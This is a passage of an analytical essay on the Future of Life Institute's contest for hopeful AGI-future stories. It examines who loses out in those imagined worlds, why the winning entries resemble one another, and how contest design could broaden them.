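Other researchers have found almost no effect of AI on the labor market. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on either, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings also reported in 2025 that the mix of occupations in the US had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release.

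These findings are compatible. A study of people with jobs can easily miss a graduate who never gets one, and averages for a whole country can hide a bad year for 23-year-olds. But AI may not explain all of the gap, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to account for these factors by comparing workers within the same firm. The Danish records ended in 2024, when AI systems were much less capable.

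A bad start to a career can be temporary. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in 2012 that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the gap closed within ten years as they moved to better employers. In Wood's timeline, a 23-year-old who can't find work in 2026 can't recover this way, because by 2040 almost nobody has a job to move to.

### When the winners live abroad

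In the China shock, many of the winners and losers lived under the same government, which could have taxed the winners to compensate the losers. The outsourcing industry in the Philippines employs about 1.8 million people, many of whom answer calls from American customers. If a company in Ohio replaces some of these workers with AI, the savings go mostly to its owners and customers, and the Philippine government can't tax either group.

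Some countries are even more exposed because their workers live abroad and send money home. The World Bank estimated that such payments were worth about 38% of Tonga's GDP in 2024. Many Tongans pick fruit and do other seasonal work in Australia and New Zealand, which robots may soon be able to do. According to the Future of Life Institute interview, people in *To Light* do manual labour by operating walking machines from a distance. With such a machine, a Tongan might pick apples in New Zealand from home, but she would lose that job too once an AI could operate it.

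*Digital Nations* describes a different Tongan loss, that of the land itself, and contains one of the few examples of compensation in the contest worlds. Whitaker told the Future of Life Institute that the rest of the world recognises Tonga as a digital state because "we have to do right by this". Recognition protects the Tongans' standing as a nation, but no payment can replace family burial places, and Kamande thought it sad to lose land that people are used to.

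### Dying a few years too early

About 60 million people die each year. At that rate, nearly a billion would die between 2022 and 2038, when rejuvenation therapies are in wide use in Wood's timeline. Most of them aren't losers by the strict definition, because they missed a gain rather than suffering a loss. Patricia's golf partners, for example, would have died of the same diseases if nobody had built AGI.

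This also shows a weakness in the definition, because people can fairly complain about missing a gain. Effective drugs for HIV became available in 1996 but at first cost more than $10,000 a year, so very few Africans could get them. Even after prices fell, South Africa's government delayed providing them. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the delay had caused the deaths of more than 330,000 people. Those people were no worse off than if nobody had invented the drugs, but few would say they had lost nothing.

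The Future of Life Institute (2023) introduced its episode on *To Light* by asking how life extension might create new social and political divides. Yass avoids the worst of these divides by having drones hand out the pill for free. Wood wrote that cheap treatment reaches every country and class by 2045, but he didn't explain who gets it first, or whether the 23% who take anti-ageing drugs in 2031 include anyone in poor countries such as Chad.

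Losing a job could also make someone miss the treatments. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found in 2009 that the death rate of experienced male workers in Pennsylvania rose by 50 to 100% in the year after a mass layoff. They estimated that a man who lost his job at 40 would die a year to a year and a half earlier. In Wood's world, dying that much earlier could take a century off his life. The worst losses fall on people who don't survive the 2020s, because those who do have a very long time to make up for a bad decade.

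### People who say no

Money can at least partly help most people who lose out, but it does little for those who object to the new world itself. Yass told the Future of Life Institute that people who refuse the life-extending pill are the biggest problem left in his world after alignment, though they can take it whenever they change their minds. Riesen thought more people would hesitate than Yass expected, for religious, philosophical or mental health reasons.

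Riesen may be right. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults said they would not want medical treatment that let them live to 120 or beyond. Many were probably imagining decades in a nursing home, and a pill that kept them healthy would change some minds.

The refusers in *To Light* also have some excuse for their suspicions. In a comment under Wagner's guide to the finalists, Yass explained that people first distributed the pill illegally and that early amateur analyses turned out to be wrong. He partly blamed "evaporative cooling" for why the rumours survived in the retreats. When doubters leave a group, the people who remain are more convinced on average, so the group becomes harder to persuade each time outsiders win someone over.

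Suppose Ruth is 70 and lives in one of these retreats. She has her house, her garden and medicine as good as today's. By most economic measures she has lost nothing, but she expected to grow old among other old people. Instead, her sister looks thirty, and her children regard her coming death as a mistake she could correct immediately. Visitors pity her for her age, which her neighbours used to respect.

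Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, so they also disagree about whether this future could be good for Ruth even though she thinks it is bad. If only pleasure and pain matter, she could be wrong, and a happy old age would mean that she was. If getting what she wants matters, the future is worse for her the more it frustrates her wishes. If some things, such as health and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them, a long life might be good for her even while she rejects it. Under any of these views, an author who describes only other people's happiness hasn't shown that the future is good for Ruth.

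It also matters whether Ruth's wishes are about her own life or other people's. Her wish to grow old with her sister is about her own life, and the pill has frustrated it. If she wished that strangers would die at 80, most people would say that they don't harm her by living longer. In Wood's timeline, the "naturality advocates" chant that 120 is enough "for anyone", which is a demand about other people's lives. Wood gave his objectors the weaker complaint, which made them easy to dismiss. So even if a future is good overall and nobody has treated Ruth unfairly, it might still be bad for her.

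The example of the Amish suggests that refusers can do well if everyone else makes room for them. About 400,000 Amish live in North America, mostly in the United States, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years because families are large and most children stay. If the refusers in *To Light* grew at that rate, they wouldn't stay few for long. American law lets Amish children leave school after eighth grade and exempts many Amish from Social Security. The Amish also depend on outsiders to buy their furniture. If goods were nearly free, that furniture would be harder to sell unless people wanted handmade things again, as they do in *Crossing Points*.

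Trying to persuade refusers respects them only if they have a real chance of remaining unpersuaded. Yass's rule against pressure would do little to protect Ruth if an AI as persuasive as Celestia visited her every week. A fairer rule might have a person make the case to her once, and again only when she asks.

Her grandson is a harder case. The US Supreme Court held in 1944 that parents may make martyrs of themselves but not of their children. Usually the boy could wait until he is eighteen and choose for himself, since the pill will still be available. But if he gets leukaemia at seven, he can't wait, and somebody has to decide whether a drone may land in the retreat.

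## Why the same features recur

A story about whether a drone may land in the retreat would not have fit any of FLI's 14 prompts. It would also be hard to tell in 1,000 words, and some readers would hate it however it ended. Any of these reasons could explain why an author left it out, and similar ones could explain why so many good futures look alike.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
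| The contest's rules and judges | Authors with a different brief write different futures |
| The authors' backgrounds | The stories reflect the community's habits, including its politics and diet |
| The needs of a short story | Subjects that take long to explain drop out, and longer works bring them back |
| The wish to please a wide public | Divisive ideas disappear, and fiction for insiders is stranger |
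| The assumptions are correct | People with other briefs and backgrounds arrive at the same features |

All five explanations could be partly true, but they call for different responses. If FLI's rules cause the repetition, FLI could easily change them, but nothing would need changing if the same features recur because the writers are right.

### Easy mode

Readers began arguing about the rules soon after the Future of Life Institute announced the contest on the EA Forum. Much of the argument was about takeoff, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Several readers expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and then a singularity, a change so fast and complete that nobody can foresee what comes after. They didn't think a story could be plausible if the US, the EU and China were still balancing each other five years after AGI.

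A defender of the rules argued that AGI could exist for six years before the singularity. In one well-known account of slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over eight years, which takes growth of about 9% a year, before it first doubles in two. If growth reaches 9% halfway through the eight years, and people call the AI of that moment "AGI", four years remain, followed by the two-year doubling. A user called Czynski replied that even this scenario would massively disrupt world politics, and that the rules described "no takeoff at all".

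Aguirre wrote that FLI had wanted a scenario that was interesting but "not too interesting". FLI varied one thing at a time and did not claim that its scenario was the most likely outcome. He noted that forecasters on Metaculus, a site he had co-founded, then put the chance of a takeoff longer than 60 months at about 20%. One reader distrusted that figure because people who expect a singularity have little reason to compete for points that will be worthless afterwards. Even at face value, the figure meant that FLI had asked everyone to write about a case that forecasters thought was a quarter as likely as the alternative.

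A different objection came from a user called kokotajlod, evidently Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. He didn't mind the futures being good but worried about how authors would make them good. The outcome depends partly on things people can't really influence, such as the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of alignment, and whether a small disaster comes first as a warning. An author who needs a happy ending will tend to set all of these to "easy mode".

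Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine a similar contest in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. Writers would make the virus less infectious, the masks more effective and the public more obedient than they really were. A government that planned from these stories might order lockdowns harsh enough to badly damage the economy but too mild to control the virus.

As a remedy, he proposed that authors keep the background realistic and then describe actions that lead to a good outcome. The actions could be extremely difficult, since people can still aim for them. He suggested explaining this to contestants and marking down entries that ignored it. FLI agreed in its reply that the interesting futures are the ones that go well because of what people do rather than luck, and promised to consider adjusting the rules.

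Wagner later admitted to playing on easy mode himself, because his story made the spread of prediction markets look effortless. By Kokotajlo's standard this is a fairly minor case, since people can choose to adopt a new institution. *Crossing Points* is a clearer case, because AGI stays rare there because of its price, which depends mostly on engineering. *To Light* is another, because its researchers turn out to be able to read what an AI believes.

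Easy mode helps explain why authors who disagree about nearly everything else still make similar assumptions. FLI set the ending in advance, and only a few background facts make it easy to reach. Vassar thought humanity's chances of surviving AGI were tiny, but he still gave his characters an AGI they could contain.

### Propaganda or a goal

Czynski thought the contest was actively harmful, partly because a truly good future would frighten people today and FLI was asking for familiar ones. Wagner, who hadn't yet entered, defended FLI. He listed "pure propaganda" among the bad ways to describe utopia, meaning that the writer gives up on honesty and makes up something that sounds nice. Czynski replied that this precisely described the contest. Kokotajlo agreed with this criticism to the extent that the rules were artificial, though he said he would have supported the contest enthusiastically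 without those rules.

Wagner mainly replied that a story can state a goal. He compared the entries to the early business plan of a rocket company that means to build a private launcher, pay for it with NASA contracts and eventually settle Mars. Such a plan is unlikely and overly specific science fiction, but engineers can use it to decide what to work on. He said an author who gives AGI a 30% chance of going well can fairly write about that 30%, but a story about a 0.001% chance would mislead people unless its author looked hard for the most realistic route.

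This answers the charge of propaganda well but only partly answers the one about easy mode. The rocket company's plan was useful because it used the real laws of physics. If its founders had assumed weaker gravity, their engineers would have built the wrong rocket.

Kokotajlo then suggested a scenario that would satisfy the rules, in which an aligned AGI has all the real power but releases new technology slowly to avoid shocking people. It also leaves many decisions to Washington, Brussels and Beijing because people still want those governments to matter. In Wagner's similar idea, the inventor of an aligned AGI asks it for 15% economic growth a year for 30 years, which would make the economy about 66 times as large. Czynski objected that somebody less modest would soon build a second AGI and ruin the plan. Wagner told Kokotajlo that he was already doing exactly the work FLI wanted, and by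 the end the two mostly agreed.

Kokotajlo's version technically follows the rules, but its balance of power exists only because the AGI allows it. If an author left that out of the two short stories, readers would wrongly think that three governments were in charge.

Wagner understood FLI to want a goal that most ordinary people could support, including people in China, and not only readers of LessWrong. He also worried that the most plausible route to a good 2045 might be one that FLI wouldn't want to publish, such as a group of geniuses at an AI lab secretly running things. Authors would then write about a less plausible route, such as the great powers governing AI together for the benefit of all.

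If these features recur because writers want to please a wide public, insiders' fiction should be stranger, and it is. In a novel that nobody commissioned, Celestia turns the human race into ponies, while only one of the eight contest worlds makes uploading a main feature. Franklin cut the coup from *Hall of Mirrors* because it was too controversial, which is more direct evidence of the wish to please.

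Kokotajlo has since faced a complaint similar to his own. MIRI was criticizing the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* when it remarked on "wildly optimistic miracles", although he and his colleagues had chosen the background facts themselves and no contest required them to write an ending in which people survive.

### Doom about the climate, but not about AI

When Wagner came back to the discussion as a finalist, he wrote that many of the stories had surprised him by being so "dystopian and pessimistic", which suggests that the rules hadn't simply forced authors to be cheerful. The stories were full of gloom about megacorporations and the climate crisis, but hardly any of it was about alignment, and many contestants didn't seem to realise that alignment was difficult at all.

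This counts against the idea that optimism makes all of these futures alike, and it fits the fact that a story needs something to go wrong. It also fits Kokotajlo's worry. An author can include a flooded coast or a greedy company and still reach a good ending, but an AI that nobody can align would kill the characters before 2045. Authors were therefore free to be gloomy about anything except whether AI could be aligned.

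The judges might have made the winners more alike than the entries as a whole. Wagner's guide to the finalists, which he wrote before FLI announced the results, gives a little evidence about the judges' taste. Besides his own world, he picked out five others by number, and all five finished in the top eight. Five picked at random from the other 19 finalists would all finish there about once in 550 tries.

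At least one well-read member of the forum shared the judges' taste, so it was not eccentric. Those entries may simply have been better. They were also quite varied. Wagner admired *Core Central* for feeling like a professional "consensus optimistic baseline scenario", *To Light* for its wild science fiction, and *Hall of Mirrors* for its pessimism about people's motives.

A second contest with different rules would be a better test. Aguirre said FLI wanted to explore other ground rules, including more radical ones. FLI's 2024 contest was about risks, so it can't serve as the comparison.

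### Nearly half don't eat meat

The 2024 EA Survey, which 2,078 people answered, gives a fairly detailed picture of the community around these stories:

| Characteristic | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Men | 69% |
| White | 75% |
| Living in the US | 34% |
| Living in the UK | 14% |
| Living elsewhere in Europe | 32% |
| On the left or centre-left | 70% |
| On the right or centre-right | 5% |
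| Vegan or vegetarian | 46% |

Respondents' average age was 32, and only about 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries. Nobody knows how well the survey represents the wider community, because there is no membership list to check it against. Less committed people probably answered less often.

LessWrong looks similar. In its 2023 census, about half of the roughly 550 respondents lived in the US, and the average age was 30.5. Its readers overlap with those of the blog Astral Codex Ten, which runs a larger survey. According to *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, the blog's respondents averaged 37.6 years old in 2025, compared with 50 in a 2024 survey of American adults. (The post warns that AI wrote much of the code behind the comparison, and that readers should be suspicious.)

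Some recurring features are what one would expect from this community. Its members mostly live in rich democracies, and many of the stories assume that everyone else will soon live in one too. Most members are on the left, and the contest worlds are full of dividends and basic incomes.

Nearly half the community's members don't eat meat, but *AI for the People* is the only one of its utopias to make animals a central subject. This suggests that authors didn't mainly write about what they cared about.

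Perhaps the entrants weren't typical members of the community. One of FLI's aims was to find people outside its existing network, and the entries' gloom about the climate suggests that it succeeded. Ballan points out in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that the community's concerns influence its funding and research, and respondents to the 2024 survey rated climate change among the least pressing of the listed causes. A contest full of typical respondents would probably have produced less pessimism about the climate. If the entrants were atypical, surveys of the community are weak evidence about them.

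Alternatively, some entrants may have cared about animals and kept quiet because most of the public eats meat. FLI could have distinguished between these explanations by asking entrants what they eat.

Characters who lose a career in their forties are scarce even in Wood's stories, which he wrote after decades in the mobile phone industry, so the community's youth may not explain the shortage.

### Film-makers, academics and a tea monk

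Other groups have also imagined good futures, with different authors, briefs and formats.

The Future Vision XPRIZE of 2026 was a film competition with more than $3.5 million in prizes. Entrants made a trailer of up to three minutes and wrote a treatment of up to twelve pages, showing a hopeful and abundant future that technology had helped create. XPRIZE, Google and the production company Range picked 50 finalists from more than 2,500 entries. Kelley and Inteligencia's *Future Vision XPRIZE* lists the finalists' themes as nature, oceans, energy, cities, AI, robots, biotech, space travel and meeting aliens, along with the more personal subjects of memory, consciousness, human connection and longer lives. In *Provenance*, for example, people in 2160 inherit their ancestors' memories through craft, and a young ceramicist starts to receive one that she can't bear.

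Elections, ownership, work and war are not on that list, although some of the films may touch on them. This is roughly what one would expect from a short form, since a three-minute film can show a memory passing through a clay pot much more easily than a change in the tax on capital. The same explanation works less well for FLI's contest, where entrants had nearly twice as many words for the prompts as for the stories and could have described the losers of the 2030s in their answer on inequality.

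Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, describe a workshop for which 75 people registered. Over half were academics, and the rest came mainly from nonprofits, industry and government. Most lived in the US, but some came from Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and western Europe. The organisers asked them to picture the world they would want to live in ten years later and what AI might do to bring it about. Five themes kept coming up:

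- social and economic justice;
- community and human connection;
- democratic governance;
- agency, especially control over one's own data;
- environmental sustainability.

Participants wanted everyone to have the resources for a dignified life, so something like plenty for all appears here too. They also strongly emphasized redistributing power as well as goods. They imagined AI as a shared public resource, with many people having a say in how it is built and overseen. Several groups preferred smaller models to endless scaling. None of the five themes is about living longer, mind uploading, animals or the welfare of AI systems.

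Solarpunk is a genre of hopeful science fiction about societies that run on renewable energy and live within ecological limits. Adam Flynn's *Solarpunk: Notes toward a Manifesto* (2014) summed up its values as ingenuity, generativity, independence and community. Becky Chambers's novella *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021), one of the genre's best-known recent books, follows a monk who travels between villages serving tea and listening to people's troubles. Centuries earlier, the factory robots had become conscious, declined an offer to join human society as citizens, and walked off into the wilderness. People have left half of their continent to nature. The robots could repair themselves forever but prefer to wear out, and other robots build new ones from their parts.

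| Feature | FLI's eight worlds | XPRIZE finalists | The workshop | *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material plenty | Common | The brief required it | Enough for everyone | Enough, with limits on what people take |
| Democracy | Common, in several forms | Not a listed theme | A main theme | Hardly discussed |
| Much longer lives | Common | A listed theme | Not a main theme | Robots turn it down |
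| Nature | Mostly in the background | A listed theme | A main theme | Central |
| AI systems with interests of their own | In a few worlds | Unclear | Not a main theme | Central |

These samples are too different for a count to mean much. One column covers eight prizewinners, another a blog's list of themes for 50 films, another the workshop organisers' synthesis of many sticky notes, and the last a single book chosen for its sharp contrast. The workshop was about open-source AI and looked only ten years ahead, so few people there had reason to bring up uploading. A feature's presence in several columns is therefore better evidence than its absence.

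Plenty for all is the hope least likely to depend on FLI. The XPRIZE brief required it, so its presence in the films isn't evidence of independence, but the workshop's participants and Chambers included it without being required to. The workshop's participants also raised democracy without a prompt about human rights.

Long life, by contrast, appears in the two contests about what advanced technology could do for people, but not in the other two columns, Chambers and the workshop. Chambers is American and so were most of the workshop's participants, so the wish to live for centuries is hard to explain as simply a Western habit. Enthusiasm for technology, in the contest briefs or among the entrants, seems a better explanation.

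### Perhaps the authors are right

People may keep imagining cheap goods and trustworthy advice because both are likely and good. If so, the similarity between these futures needs no other explanation.

The comparisons give this some support as a claim about what people want, but almost none as a forecast, because neither contest asked for the most likely future and the workshop asked only for a desirable one. Agreement is also weaker evidence when people have read the same books. Several of the contest's entrants knew the work of Hanson, Yudkowsky or Bostrom, and even a large group could agree on a mistake if they all got it from the same source.

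Being right about the future wouldn't explain the writers' omissions either. Someone could correctly believe that AI will make food nearly free and still have no good reason to leave chickens out of the future they describe.

How much an omission matters depends on how the parts of a good future combine. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that a "common-sense utopia", a rich, free and peaceful society much like the ones in these stories, could still fall far short of the best achievable future. One reason is that a future's value might be the product of several factors rather than their sum. A future that gets six important things 70% right is 70% as good as it could be if the factors add, but only about 12% as good if they multiply. If they multiply, a zero on any one factor, for example because billions of digital workers are suffering, would also reduce the total to zero.

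Multiplying the values of the different parts of a future is open to doubt. Most people would say that miserable chickens make a world of happy humans worse than it should be, not that they make the humans' happiness count for little. But an author who leaves out digital minds because they are only one subject among many is assuming that the values add, usually without having thought about it.

### Three remedies

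Mixed teams are the most popular remedy. The workshop's organisers took this further than any contest team. They put people in groups of seven to nine, mixed by sector, employer and demographic background, and kept each group together for all three sessions. They avoided pushing for consensus because that tends to silence minority views. Even so, Smith and colleagues report that participants broadly agreed on the kind of future they wanted.

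Differences appeared when the groups turned their vision into actions. For example, some proposals would legally compel companies to open their models, while others would make openness conditional on it not causing harm. The organisers found these tensions mostly by comparing proposals that would be hard to combine, rather than by watching people argue. "Democratic governance" is easy to agree on until a group has to decide who may refuse to publish a model, so a group's membership may matter less than what it has to decide.

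The workshop had no unmixed groups for comparison, and a lead organiser did much of the analysis, so its results can't establish what the mixing achieved. The evidence from *Digital Nations* is also ambiguous. Bringing in Kamande probably changed which events the timeline included, but she shared her co-authors' liberal view of education.

Another remedy is to ask about the people who are missing. The *Crossing Points* team asked whom the future would be hopeful for, and came up with the Indonesian grandfather and the HUMEN, who are terrorists with a reasonable complaint. But a team that chooses to ask that question probably already cares about the answer. FLI's prompts are slightly better evidence that asking helps, because every entrant got them. Each complete entry had to discuss inequality and name a human right that had fared worse, but the stories themselves didn't have to include either.

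Authors can also criticise their own worlds. Yass did so in his appendix, and Wagner admitted how easy he had made his reforms. They won first and second prize, so their candour didn't stop them from winning. But both posted their criticisms on the EA Forum, where people who read only the entries wouldn't see them. FLI could have easily acted on Kokotajlo's advice by asking every entrant for 250 words on which facts in their world depended on luck and what would happen without that luck.

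None of the three explanations has been properly tested, although a contest is a good place to do so. FLI could have given a random half of its 144 teams a fifteenth prompt about who lost out during the transition. If 14 of the 72 teams without the prompt and 29 of the 72 with it included such a person in their short stories, a gap that large would arise by chance alone less than one time in a hundred. The count should cover only the short stories, because every team with the prompt would have to mention the losers somewhere, and could easily do so in answer 15 while leaving them out of its story.
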